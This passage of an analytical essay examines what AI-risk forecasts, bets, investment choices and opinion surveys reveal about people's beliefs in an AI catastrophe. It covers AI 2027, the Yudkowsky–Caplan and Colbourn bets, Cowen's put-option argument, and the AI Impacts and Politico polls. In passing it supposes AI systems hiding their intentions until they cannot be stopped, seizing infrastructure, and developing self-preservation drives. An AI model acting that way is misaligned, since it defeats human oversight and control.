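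According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031 when AI 2027 came out. By January 2026 their medians had moved to December 2030 and January 2035. Several newspapers covered the change, and Inc. ran the headline "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027". The headline presented the most likely year for AGI as a confident date for extinction, which even the scenario's darker ending put three years later. Some reports also compared the old modal year with a new median, which made a delay of about two and a half years in Kokotajlo's forecast look a year longer.

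### Pinker's reading of *AI 2027*

Pinker returned to the story in November 2026, during a public quarrel with Scott Alexander, who co-wrote it. Alexander had challenged him to a debate and called his writing on AI dishonourable. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) quotes the passage about mid-2030 and calls *AI 2027* "a forecast". He says it is "not just a thought experiment", because Alexander has put the probability of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three.

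Pinker is right that Alexander takes the danger seriously, and he reports that 2027 was the modal year and that the authors' medians were "somewhat longer". But he mentions the year while discussing when humans might be "extinguished", and remarks that it is only about six weeks away, so a reader could easily conclude that the authors thought extinction most likely in 2027. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gave even AGI only a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2034. Given those figures, Alexander should refuse an even-odds bet on AGI by 2027, and certainly one on extinction by then.

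But the *AI 2027* team caused much of the confusion. They put a year in the title and kept it after Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, because rewriting a nearly finished draft would have taken too long. They mentioned the change in a footnote and now concede that they didn't report their medians very prominently. They also published the story with research appendices and forecasting models, which encouraged readers to treat it as the output of a calculation. Alexander's launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, introduced the team by citing its members' forecasting records. In July 2026 he wrote in *Introducing Plan A* that the scenario had "predicted" the rise of coding agents, and that the group's new work, a plan for a good outcome, "isn't another prediction". If the team takes credit for the scenario's accurate predictions, critics may reasonably count its errors too.

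Friendly readers also read AI 2027 as a forecast. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a largely admiring review, called it a "scenario/forecast". In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt responded to what he called "the AI 2027 predictions" by publishing his own, so that he could gloat at Christmas 2027 if he was right. Alexander had asked for something similar, hoping the story would be concrete enough to provoke people who disagreed into writing alternatives.

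*Our Future Is Being Devoured By Feral Thought Experiments* argues more broadly that much writing about AI starts from a supposedly definite future and interprets the present as a path towards it, citing *AI 2027* as an example. It also suggests that some of these ideas influence people who don't fully believe them. Someone who accepted a story only for planning could gradually come to find it more likely because she has spent so long reasoning from it. Pinker had given a similar warning when arguing for his bet with Rees, saying that people find a scenario probable if they can imagine it.

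The opposite mistake is to infer that disaster is unlikely because one detailed scenario is unlikely. The biological weapons of mid-2030 are only one way things could go wrong. A scenario with an 11% probability might be one of several that end in catastrophe, so a critic who refutes one of its steps has lowered the total probability of catastrophe but hasn't shown that it is small.

### "Could" and "if"

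Sometimes a single word is all that marks a warning as a possibility rather than a forecast. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The Ringer's *The AI Apocalypse Bracket* (2026) quotes him accurately, but asks under its headline, "Is AI really likely to wipe out humanity within the next decade?" The question changes "could" to "likely" and extends the period from about four years to ten. The longer period matches the statement by his former colleague Hubinger, but Hubinger's figure of ">10%" supports "could", not "likely".

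Coxon's use of "could" made this easier, because the word fits a credence of 1% as well as one of 60%, and listeners have to supply the number themselves. Their numbers can differ widely. In 1951, Sherman Kent, a senior analyst at the CIA, and his colleagues wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Kent meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but when he asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase with him, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

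Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press to sound sensible. If that is true, listeners have some reason to treat an insider's "could" as an understatement. Someone who tells the public that insiders soften their language should therefore state his own probability, because otherwise people will guess what it is.

Many people remember Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as a prediction that everyone will die, even though the title begins with a condition. Max Harms, who works with them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writes that "we predict conditional doom, but also conditional hope". He separates three claims in the book: that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die; that humanity may plausibly build it that way; and that people should take dramatic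 action to stop until they have better methods. Yudkowsky and Soares call the first claim "an easy call", but they don't think it is easy to say whether anyone will build superintelligence soon.

Suppose one of them is 95% sure of the first claim and thinks there is a 50% chance that superintelligence will be built with present methods. If every other path is safe, the unconditional risk is 47.5%. A treaty that cut the chance of building it to 20% would lower the risk to 19% without changing this person's opinion of the technology. Harms dislikes the single number p(doom) for this reason. He objects to people who say their p(doom) is low because humanity might stop, since stopping is the book's proposal.

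He was replying to the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who thinks the authors are far too pessimistic and puts the risk of extinction or permanent loss of control from misaligned AI at 2.6%. The blogger reached that figure by multiplying five probabilities:

- 90% that someone builds superintelligent agents;
- 30% that ordinary training fails to make them safe;
- 30% that better methods also fail;
- 40% that people don't shut the AIs down after a near miss;
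- 80% that the AIs are then able to defeat humanity.

Harms argues that chains like this give numbers that are too low, because people pick moderate values at every stage and overlook other routes to the same outcome. Bentham's Bulldog had anticipated this objection, saying that he made each figure conditional on the earlier failures. Whoever is right, two of the five stages depend on people taking protective action, since the 10% chance that nobody builds superintelligence includes a worldwide ban. Without those two stages, and with the other figures unchanged, the product is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 7.2%. His full estimate is nearly two-thirds lower because he expects people either to hold back or to stop in time, which they are more likely to do if someone has warned them.

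## What AI bets and investments reveal about belief

Some people who worry about AI have accepted bets on it, and the terms of those bets narrow down what they could have believed when they agreed. The terms often don't narrow it down much, because interest rates and a desire for publicity also affect whether a bet is worth taking.

### Two bets on the end of the world

In January 2017, Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100. In return Yudkowsky promised to pay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. In 2026 Greg Colbourn, an investor who supports the campaign group PauseAI, accepted the same odds. Caplan paid him $250, and Colbourn will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, on the same date.

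If money in 2030 were worth as much to the two men as money today, both would break even at 50%. But having the use of money for several years is worth something. Suppose a pessimist receives A now, promises to pay B after t years, and could otherwise borrow at a yearly real interest rate of r (the rate after inflation). With credence p in the disaster, she breaks even when

A × (1 + r)^t = B × (1 − p), so p = 1 − A × (1 + r)^t / B.

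Yudkowsky had the money for nearly 13 years and Colbourn has it for less than four, so the same odds give very different results. The table uses 13 years for the first bet and 3.7 for the second.

| Real interest rate | Break-even probability, 2017 bet | Break-even probability, 2026 bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 5% | 6% | 40% |
| 10% | worth taking even at 0% | 29% |

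At 5% interest, Yudkowsky needed to put the chance of extinction by 2030 at about 6% to break even on his bet, while Colbourn needed to put it at about 40%. Caplan noticed that the newer bet was a much better deal for him, since he would double his money in under four years. He added that doomers should think the newer bet favors them, because AI had advanced faster than most people expected and it was now easier to see how he might lose. That progress may be a reason for a pessimist to raise her estimate, but she would have to raise it from 6% to 40% before the new terms were as good for her as the old ones.

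A woman might give extinction by 2030 a 15% chance and campaign for a treaty to prevent it. If she thinks the treaty would remove most of the risk, 15% could be far above her action threshold. Yet she should refuse the terms that Colbourn accepted. She would receive $250 now and have an 85% chance of having to repay $500, which at 5% interest is an expected cost of about $355 in today's money. She could offer to repay about $350 instead. In 2017, with the same credence and interest rate, she should have accepted the same terms.

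The terms reveal even less about Caplan, and we know he finds the danger fanciful only because he said so. He described his bet with Yudkowsky as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 would have doubled by 2030 anyway. If he could earn 2% elsewhere, his side was worth taking as long as he saw at least a 65% chance of being repaid. Someone who gave AI doom a 30% chance could therefore have taken it too.

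### Loans, defaults and jokes

The economist Scott Sumner asked in a comment on Caplan's announcement how the bet differed from any other loan. Financially, the two hardly differ. The 2017 bet was an unsecured loan at 5.5% real interest, and the 2026 bet is one at about 21%. A borrower wouldn't have to repay an ordinary loan after the end of the world either, so a pessimist who can get a lower rate from a bank should borrow there instead.

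The calculation also assumes that the pessimist will certainly pay if she loses. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that she will be unable or unwilling to, her break-even probability for the 2026 bet falls from 40% to about 25%. The sceptic can protect himself by asking her to set the repayment aside, but this removes most of her reason for betting. If she receives $250 and has to lock up $500 until 2030, she has less to spend before the disaster than if she had never bet.

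She must also be able to do something worthwhile with the money in time, and care only about the money. Yudkowsky cared about something else. In a comment on Caplan's post, he explained that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one on the Go match between the program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, and one on Donald Trump's election. Caplan had won every bet he made, so Yudkowsky proposed, half in jest, to use Caplan's winning streak and his own losing streak to save the world. His terms required Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky strongly preferred the world not to be destroyed. Yudkowsky stressed that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance", but he allowed that readers could infer something from the date, since survival to 2030 had seemed the most he could reasonably ask for.

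Another commenter described an older bet with Yudkowsky that would fit his conditional warning better. The commenter says he paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, and that Yudkowsky will owe him $1,000, adjusted for inflation, only if somebody creates a superintelligent AI that doesn't share human goals and the world survives it. Leaving interest aside, Yudkowsky should have accepted only if he thought there was less than a 1% chance that he would have to pay. Someone could think that either because they expect such an AI to kill everyone or because they doubt that anyone will ever build one.

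### A bet that is also a campaign

Colbourn made a larger bet with Vasco Grilo two years before his bet with Caplan. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) sets out the terms. Grilo transferred €10,000 to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, they must transfer €20,000, adjusted for American inflation, to Grilo or an organisation of his choice in January 2028. Grilo's current choice is The Humane League, an animal welfare charity.

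Grilo puts the risk of human extinction at one in ten million a year. Colbourn told him that AGI was at most five years away and had about a 90% chance of leading to doom. The bet required much less disagreement than this. Grilo keeps his savings in a global share fund and assumes that it will earn 5% a year after inflation. Over the three years and eight months of the bet, his €10,000 would have grown to about €12,000, which is 60% of what Colbourn has promised to pay. So Grilo gains on average if he thinks he is at least 60% likely to be paid. At the same rate of return, Colbourn breaks even if he thinks there is a 40% chance that he won't have to pay.

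According to Grilo, Colbourn thought extinction was slightly less than 50% likely by the deadline. On those figures the bet was reasonable for him, but one commenter called it bad because Colbourn could have borrowed €10,000 for PauseAI and repaid about €15,000 four years later. Colbourn replied that he had no stable income and couldn't get a bank loan, but could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10%. At that rate he would have owed roughly €14,000 instead of €20,000.

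He had other reasons for preferring the bet. He called signalling his major motivation and wrote that he wanted "to show how serious I am about this". He also thought the money would do more than twice as much good at PauseAI in 2024 as in 2028. He would count the bet as a win if the attention persuaded even one more person to take the danger as seriously as he did.

Colbourn's bet was therefore advocacy as well as a wager, which makes it harder to work out his credence from the terms. If he had given extinction by the deadline only a 15% chance, the bet would have cost him about €4,200 on average in today's money, assuming 5% interest. He would still have accepted if he valued the publicity, or the early donation, at more than that. Several commenters complained about this, and one thought it slightly bad for people to present a losing bet as a report of their beliefs when they hoped to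 recover the loss in publicity.

Colbourn denied that he was making a losing bet. He thought he had about a 50% chance of never having to pay, and he expected his investments to more than double in the meantime if the world survived. The investment return alone would justify the bet, because anyone who can double their money after inflation before the repayment falls due should take these terms even if they are certain that everyone will live.

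The sum was large enough to matter to him, and he had offered to bet much more, up to $250,000, and to sell a rental house if he lost. He had trouble finding an opponent. He also needed a way to guarantee payment, because he had heard that a court would probably not enforce a contract that used the house as security. He had wanted to bet "with enemies, not friends", meaning people who think AI should advance faster, but Grilo had until recently given most of his donations to a fund that mainly supports AI safety. He later found an opponent in Caplan, who scoffs at the whole idea.

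### Taking a side without expecting it to win

Bets on economic growth don't need prepayment, and people worried about AI have made larger ones. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records a bet that five people agreed on the social network X in August 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 on fast growth, against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and one other. MacAskill's side wins if American output per person, after inflation, rises to at least 15% above its previous peak within a single year at any time up to the end of 2033. A rebound from a recession doesn't count, and if official statistics ever include AI systems in the population, the bettors will still divide output by the number of humans.

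The break-even probability is 60,000 / 300,000, or 20%. Suppose MacAskill thinks there is a 30% chance of such growth. He stakes $10,000 of his own against $40,000 from Moll, so his expected gain is 0.3 × 40,000 − 0.7 × 10,000 = $5,000. He should accept even though he thinks he has a 70% chance of losing, so it would be wrong to report his acceptance as a prediction of explosive growth by 2033. Someone who thinks the chance is 10% should refuse the same terms, and it would be wrong to say that she had ruled such growth out.

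The two sides also don't have to disagree by much. Someone with a credence of 21% could join MacAskill, and someone with a credence of 19% could join Moll. The true gap is probably wider, since few people would bother to bet for a negligible expected profit, but we can't tell how wide from the terms.

The 20% figure also assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the bettors in either outcome. If growth has made everyone rich, the winnings may matter less. A bettor who values a dollar half as much after a boom would need a credence of at least one in three to take the fast-growth side. MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity that works on AI safety or other existential risks, so their value to him depends on how useful the money would be to that charity after a boom.

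In his bet with Caplan, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in any year up to the end of 2044, gross world product is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. According to Caplan, Karnofsky believes his own side would have lost in every earlier 20-year period of human history. Karnofsky's break-even probability is 1,000 / 6,000, or about 17%. He could reach it by giving a boom 16% and a collapse 1%, or the other way round, so his acceptance doesn't show which outcome he fears or hopes for. The bet is also void if either man dies before it is settled, so it would pay nothing in a catastrophe that killed one of them.

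### The demand to short the market

Most worriers have made no such bets, but nearly all of them with savings have had to decide how to invest. Cowen has argued for several years that their portfolios reveal what they really believe. In a November 2023 Bloomberg column, republished by Advisor Perspectives (2023), he noted that market prices did not reflect the risk of doom. He thought that a person who expected AI to end the world could probably profit before then by betting on wild price swings and by shorting the market, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. When Cowen asked pessimists whether they had adjusted their portfolios, they almost always said no. At the time he took a generous view of this, thinking they were too sensible to work out every decision in life from probabilities, and he praised those who were trying to make AI safer.

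Cowen was less patient a year later. Marginal Revolution's *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (2024) lists ten excuses he had heard from effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and often worries about AI. Some said they did not know when the world would end, some asked what use money would be if it did, and some preferred to own shares in the chip maker Nvidia. Cowen called the excuses "first-order wrong" and mostly left his readers to work out why. To those who didn't see why they should gamble, he replied that, given their other views, they would be hedging. He also suggested treating market prices as a kind of referendum on predictions of doom, and said the prices offered "basically zero support" for those predictions.

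Share prices are a poor guide to whether investors expect an AI catastrophe, because expectations of a boom and of a disaster push prices in opposite directions. In a simple model where companies pay out all their earnings, a share is worth 1 / (r + h − g) times its yearly earnings, where r is the return that investors require, h is the yearly chance that everything ends, and g is the growth rate of earnings. With r at 8%, h at zero and g at 3%, the share is worth 20 times earnings. If investors come to expect a 2% yearly chance of doom and also 5% growth, it is still worth 20 times earnings. Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, made an argument of this type in October 2026. He said that his own valuation, with doom included, gave about the multiple at which large American companies already trade. But he titled the next part of the discussion "Interest Rates: Where Cowen Has Me".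 Interest rates are harder for people worried about AI to explain away, because anyone who expects to be either rich or dead soon has reason to save less and borrow more. If many investors held either expectation, real rates should be high.

Chivers replied in August 2026 that shorting would be a terrible idea in a boom and pointless if everyone died. The put options that Cowen recommended on Marginal Revolution, at $5,000 or $10,000 a year, address the first objection because worriers could keep the rest of their money in shares.

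A put option gives its owner the right to sell something at a fixed price until a certain date. Suppose a share index stands at 100, and for 0.50 you can buy the right to sell it at 60 at any time in the next year. Traders call this option *out of the money* because nobody would use it at today's prices. If the index never falls below 60, the option expires and you lose your 0.50. If it falls to 35, you can buy at 35 and sell at 60, so the option is worth 25, or fifty times what you paid. If the index doubled instead, you would still lose only 0.50, whereas an investor who had shorted it at 100 would lose 100. So Chivers could bet on a crash without giving up much of the gain from a boom.

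Cowen also had an answer for people who pointed to their Nvidia shares. He argued that buying shares proves little, because they usually earn a normal return even when the owner's theory is wrong. Short positions, he wrote, "reveal your true soul". Buying Nvidia is still consistent with worrying about AI, since worriers think AI will be powerful and might be deadly, though the purchase shows confidence only in the first of those beliefs.

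### Whether a crash would come first

The second half of Chivers's reply depends on the order of events, and Cowen expected puts to pay out first in many of the bad scenarios. Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* quotes a social media critic who disagreed, arguing that AIs will already control all infrastructure by the time any humans start to worry about a takeover.

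Cowen answered that the critic was already worried about a takeover, and that if the evidence had convinced him, it should also convince other people as cyberattacks and other problems multiplied. He also asked how the critic could know now about an end so sudden and secret that nobody could see it coming. Cowen found the position absurd, though he granted that it did not strictly contradict itself. He added that someone who bought puts out of savings and then died suddenly would have lost nothing, because she would never have spent the savings anyway.

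A post on the blog Strange Loop Canon makes a similar point. Traders make money by being right before other people are, so someone who refuses every trade must think both that she is right and that she can't persuade anyone else in time. According to the post, she could keep buying long-dated puts unless she expects an almost instantaneous catastrophe. The blogger started out thinking that a bet might be available even to people who do expect one, but he ended up conceding that none is.

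Cowen's argument is strong against anyone who says that the danger is obvious and growing, because they should expect more people to notice it, including some who own shares. It is weaker against someone whose worry rests on a theoretical argument, for example that a capable AI would hide its intentions until it could no longer be stopped. That person can be convinced today without expecting any public event that would convince investors. Even investors who do become convinced may not sell if they think AI companies will earn enormous profits in the years before any disaster, so share prices can stay high despite their alarm.

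The podcaster Rob Wiblin raised more practical problems, such as which shares to short and when. Cowen replied that someone who can't say which shares would fall doesn't have a very systemic risk in mind. On timing, he said that someone who expects calamities within ten years can keep buying shorter options instead of one that lasts a decade. That works, but she pays every year until the crash, so the total cost depends on how long she waits.

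In September 2026, Yglesias reported that the investment advice he had received from people worried about AI safety was mostly bullish. They had told him to buy Nvidia, and some recommended large purchases of call options on the whole market, which pay off if prices rise sharply. He explained that these people base their policy proposals on the chance of extinction, but their investments mostly on the expectation that AI will transform the economy.

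Suppose a woman thinks there is an 80% chance that AI doubles the value of her shares, a 10% chance that nothing much happens, and a 10% chance that everyone dies without a crash beforehand. She can ignore the last possibility when she invests, because her choice of portfolio makes no difference if she dies. If she survives, her shares will probably double, so she should own them. She may still care about the last possibility more than anything else when she votes, since a law could change how likely it is. *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025) reproduces part of a formal model with the same result, in which a higher estimate of doom gives people a reason to spend more now but doesn't change how they should divide their savings between shares and bonds. However, the model keeps the average return and riskiness of shares constant over time, so it leaves out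 the crash that Cowen expects.

Yglesias found it "a little embarrassing" for people worried about AI safety that their view is so hard to tell apart from optimism about AI. A worrier and an enthusiast who both expect a boom will own many of the same shares, so an observer can't tell them apart by their portfolios alone.

### What a put option tests

Suppose a put pays fifty times its price if the market crashes within the year, and nothing otherwise. Someone who gives a crash a 0.5% chance expects to get back 50 × 0.005 = $0.25 per dollar spent, while someone who gives it a 3% chance expects $1.50. The put breaks even on average if the chance of a crash is 2% a year. On Cowen's budget of $5,000, the first person would expect to lose $3,750 a year and the second to gain $2,500. If the market crashed, either would collect $250,000.

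The relevant event is a *tradable crash*, in which prices fall far enough, and for long enough before any final disaster, that the owner of a put can collect and use the money. This is different from extinction. Two people might both give extinction a 10% chance over the next decade, or about 1% a year. If the first thinks an AI would seize control without warning, she may give a tradable crash a 0.5% chance each year and should not buy the put. If the second expects years of worsening cyberattacks, most of which humanity would survive, he may give it a 3% chance and should buy. A third person might think that extinction by AI is impossible but that AI shares are a bubble with a 5% chance of bursting each year. He should want the put more than either of them, because he expects to get back 2.5 units for every unit he spends.

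So if a worrier refuses the put, that is some evidence that she gives a tradable crash less than about a 2% chance each year. What her refusal implies about her view of extinction depends on whether she expects such a crash to come first, and a critic would have to ask her. A payout would be just as hard to interpret, because the market might crash after governments made the world safer by halting AI development.

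If the second person in the example is right that a crash has a 3% chance each year, there is still a 74% chance that none occurs in ten years. He would then have spent $50,000 on options that all expired worthless, and he might look foolish even though each purchase was a good one by his own estimate.

The 2% figure depends on the buyer's circumstances. If a crash would also cost her her job, an extra dollar might be worth twice as much to her then, and she should buy if she thinks the chance of a crash is above 1%. If money would be worth half as much to her then because she expected only a few months to live, the chance would have to be 4%. Sellers of puts also generally charge extra for taking on a rare and very large loss, so she has to think a crash is more likely than the sellers do, by enough to cover that extra charge.

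### Belief or consistent precaution

Cowen tells worriers that if they turn out to be wrong, they can think of the puts as "a mistaken insurance policy". This is good advice, but it is hard to reconcile with the conclusion he draws when they don't follow it. People buy insurance against events they think are unlikely. A homeowner who pays $600 a year for fire cover may be more than 99% sure that her house won't burn down. If her neighbour has no insurance, people don't conclude that he secretly thinks his house can't burn.

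If the puts are insurance, Cowen is asking worriers to be consistent about precaution. They want society to pay for protection against an unlikely disaster, and he asks why they don't buy some themselves. The question is reasonable, and a worrier can answer it without claiming to be confident of anything.

One answer is that a put only compensates its owner for a fall in share prices, whereas a safety law or a research grant is supposed to make the disaster less likely. Someone with $5,000 to spare may reasonably give it to a research group instead. Cowen seemed to accept something like this in his 2023 column, where he suggested giving money away as an alternative to trading. Another answer is that the sum is too large. Cowen's lower figure is a tenth of the pre-tax income of someone who earns $50,000, although in his 2024 post he asked for only a small percentage of a person's wealth.

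Not everyone can give these answers. Imagine a well-paid commentator who says that AI will probably cause a series of visible catastrophes in the next few years, keeps all his savings in shares, and wants the public to accept slower growth for safety. His forecast implies that a tradable crash is far more likely than 2% a year, and limiting his losses would cost about 1% of his wealth. If he has thought about it and still does nothing, he either doubts his forecast or has failed to apply it to his own finances.

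The commentator's portfolio alone can't show why he hasn't bought the put. Cowen has offered three explanations for this kind of inaction. In 2023 he thought that worriers were too sensible to run their lives by probabilities. In August 2026 he suspected that they sensed AI would not be so bad. In his follow-up post he wondered whether they were attached to a dramatic fear that bonds their group, and so uninterested in a duller one, such as $100 billion in extra cybersecurity costs. Only the second explanation implies that they don't believe what they say. To test that explanation, a critic would have to ask the commentator how likely he thinks a crash is, and then see whether he buys the put once someone has shown him how.

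## What people think likely and what they want done

Since 2016, researchers and pollsters have asked people both how likely they think an AI catastrophe is and what they want done about it. Many of the people who want precautions do not think a catastrophe is probable, although critics who demand bets often assume that anyone who wants strong precautions must expect one. A pollster can ask a worrier directly how likely she thinks a disaster is, whereas a critic who looks at her portfolio has to guess.

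### Researchers who want more safety work

The longest series of such surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group that questions people who publish at leading AI conferences. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the 2023 wave in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They collected answers from 2,778 researchers, 15% of those they contacted, and asked some of them how probable it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. On a separate question, 70% said society should prioritize AI safety research more or much more than it does now.

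AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the organizers wrote to 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 replies. The median had doubled to 10%, and 72% wanted more safety research.

In the first wave, in 2016, researchers answered a question about the long-run effect of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, instead of the question about extinction. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median chance they gave of an "extremely bad" effect, such as extinction, was 5%. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), 48% of them wanted society to give safety research a higher priority and 12% wanted a lower one.

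| Survey run in | Median chance of an "extremely bad" effect | Median chance of extinction or severe disempowerment | Want more safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5% | not asked | 48% |
| 2023 | 5% | 5% | 70% |
| 2024 | – | 10% | 72% |

From 2016 to 2023, researchers' median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad effect stayed at 5%, but the share who wanted more safety work rose by 22 points. Over the following year, the median estimate for extinction doubled, but the share wanting more safety work hardly changed. The comparison is rough because Grace and her colleagues invited authors from six publication venues in 2023 and from far fewer in 2016. Still, something other than the typical estimate of the risk must have persuaded many researchers in those seven years. They may have come to think that safety research was more likely to work, or that the danger was closer.

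The 2024 figures also show that many researchers support precaution while giving catastrophe a modest probability. While 72% wanted more safety research, only 26% put the risk at 25% or more. Assuming that the people who answered each question were alike, at least 46% wanted more research and put the risk below 25%. That is nearly two-thirds of everyone who wanted more safety research. Even if they could collect their winnings, all of them should refuse to bet on the catastrophe at 3-to-1 odds, and certainly at even odds.

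However, researchers disagree much more about slowing AI down than about safety research, which is a precaution with few drawbacks. AI Impacts asked what pace of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming any change affected all projects equally. In 2024, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Since 51% put the risk at 10% or more, at least 17% must have given a figure that high without choosing a slower pace. They may have thought a delay would do little good or have too many drawbacks.

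People can also be optimistic and still worry. In 2023, 68% of the researchers thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still saw at least a 5% chance of something as bad as extinction. Chivers takes a similar view.

A smaller, more recent survey by the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 29% expected AI to have a negative long-term effect on humanity. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to describe the same survey, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. If it is the same survey, over a fifth wanted to slow or stop development without expecting the long-term effect to be negative. With only 103 respondents,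 these shares could easily be off by ten points.

### Thinking the risk overstated and still worth worrying about

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 people with training or experience in machine learning how much they agreed with nine statements. He found that 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks "are generally overstated". The two figures add up to 120%, so at least 20% agreed with both statements.

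Agreeing with both statements is consistent, because a researcher who thinks the true figure is 3%, and who often hears colleagues say 50%, should think both that the risk is overstated and that it warrants concern. Respondents who worked in industry leaned slightly towards agreeing with each statement, averaging 3.6 on a five-point scale for "overstated" and 3.7 for "should be concerned".

Field also looked at which answers were correlated. People who thought the risks were overstated tended to think that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, and that we could always turn them off. They also tended to want AGI sooner. People who expected advanced AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation were more likely to think researchers should be concerned. So people who see more danger tend to want more caution, but the correlation can be weak. Field linked two answers if their correlation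 was at least 0.25, and a correlation of 0.25 means one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other.

People may disagree partly because they have read different things. Of the experts Field surveyed, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only its name. It is the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. The experts who were least concerned were also the least familiar with such ideas. Field suggests that explaining the concepts better would help, but people who already worry about AI probably read more about its dangers, so the worry may have come first.

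His sample is small and somewhat skewed. Only about one in ten people replied, and most of the ten or so safety researchers came from the fellowship programme where he was working. The five-point scale also doesn't measure what probability people had in mind when they called the risks overstated.

### Forecasters who stayed far apart

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, tried to find out why informed people disagree so much about the probability itself. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) describes a follow-up project from April and May 2023, in which the institute had eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, mostly superforecasters, exchange arguments for weeks. At the end, the worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%, about 170 times lower. Neither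 group had moved much towards the other.

With estimates that far apart, the two groups should disagree about any expensive precaution. If we count the harm of a catastrophe as 100, a measure that halves the risk is worth up to 10 to the worried group and 0.06 to the sceptics. Even the sceptics' 0.12% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of nearly ten million lives, which would justify a good deal of research.

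The two groups were much closer when they considered a longer period and a wider range of harms. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), which introduces an interview with the economist Ezra Karger about the project, notes that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within the next 1,000 years. The sceptics gave a median probability of about 30% for severe harm from AI in that time, including a collapse in population or well-being, and the worried group gave about 40%. Much of their disagreement is therefore about speed. Someone who expects the danger to develop over centuries can oppose a pause today and still want governments to learn how to control AI before it becomes dangerous. She would also win almost any bet that ended in 2030, even if she were wrong about the next century.

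The institute has since set up a standing panel of AI experts, whom it compares with superforecasters and the public. In late spring 2026 it asked about the chance of an AI-caused disaster killing at least a tenth of the world's population. Insider.gr's Greek version of a *Bloomberg* article draws on the institute's work to answer whether AI will kill us all. It concludes that nobody knows, but that the next best answer is "probably not", with odds that are still worryingly high.

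### What the public fears and what it wants

In 2023 polling of Americans by the research organization Rethink Priorities, fewer than one in ten thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within ten years, and fewer than a quarter thought it at least moderately likely within fifty. Yet about half supported a pause on some kinds of AI development, and only about a quarter opposed one.

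Fear seems to have become more common since then. In October 2025 YouGov asked 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News how likely it was that AI would destroy humanity, and 53% said somewhat or very likely. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) compares this with another result from the same survey, in which 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. The blogger wonders how this belief affects people who hold it but carry on as before. They may carry on because giving up a chatbot would mean losing something useful and would do almost nothing to reduce the risk.

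The best recent evidence on both questions is a poll that the research firm Public First ran for Politico on 13–15 September 2026, just after Coxon's resignation made the news. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports the answers of 2,064 American adults. Asked whether AI would destroy humanity, 17% said it almost certainly would, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом* adds that 15% saw a very small risk and 7% none. In the same poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development, 31% wanted it to continue and 22% didn't know.

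Since 37% called the risk significant or thought disaster almost certain, at least 11% of adults must want a pause without rating the risk that highly. At least 15% see a moderate risk or worse but don't support a pause. A critic could, however, use a prepaid bet to test the 17% who think disaster almost certain, if they expect it soon.

Political loyalties seem to affect what people want done more than what they think likely. Of voters on the left and on the right (classified by their choice in the 2024 presidential election), 17% of each group thought disaster almost certain. But 58% of those on the left wanted a pause, compared with 44% on the right. More people on the left called the risk significant, which may explain some of the gap. The rest could come from different views about regulation, or about how a pause would affect the race with China.

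People also seem more willing to support milder measures. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites a survey by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, in which 83% of Americans favoured regulating AI or slowing it down, far more than the 48% who told Public First they wanted a pause. Different pollsters using different wording will get different results, but we should expect a gap in this direction if people weigh the drawbacks of a precaution as well as the danger.

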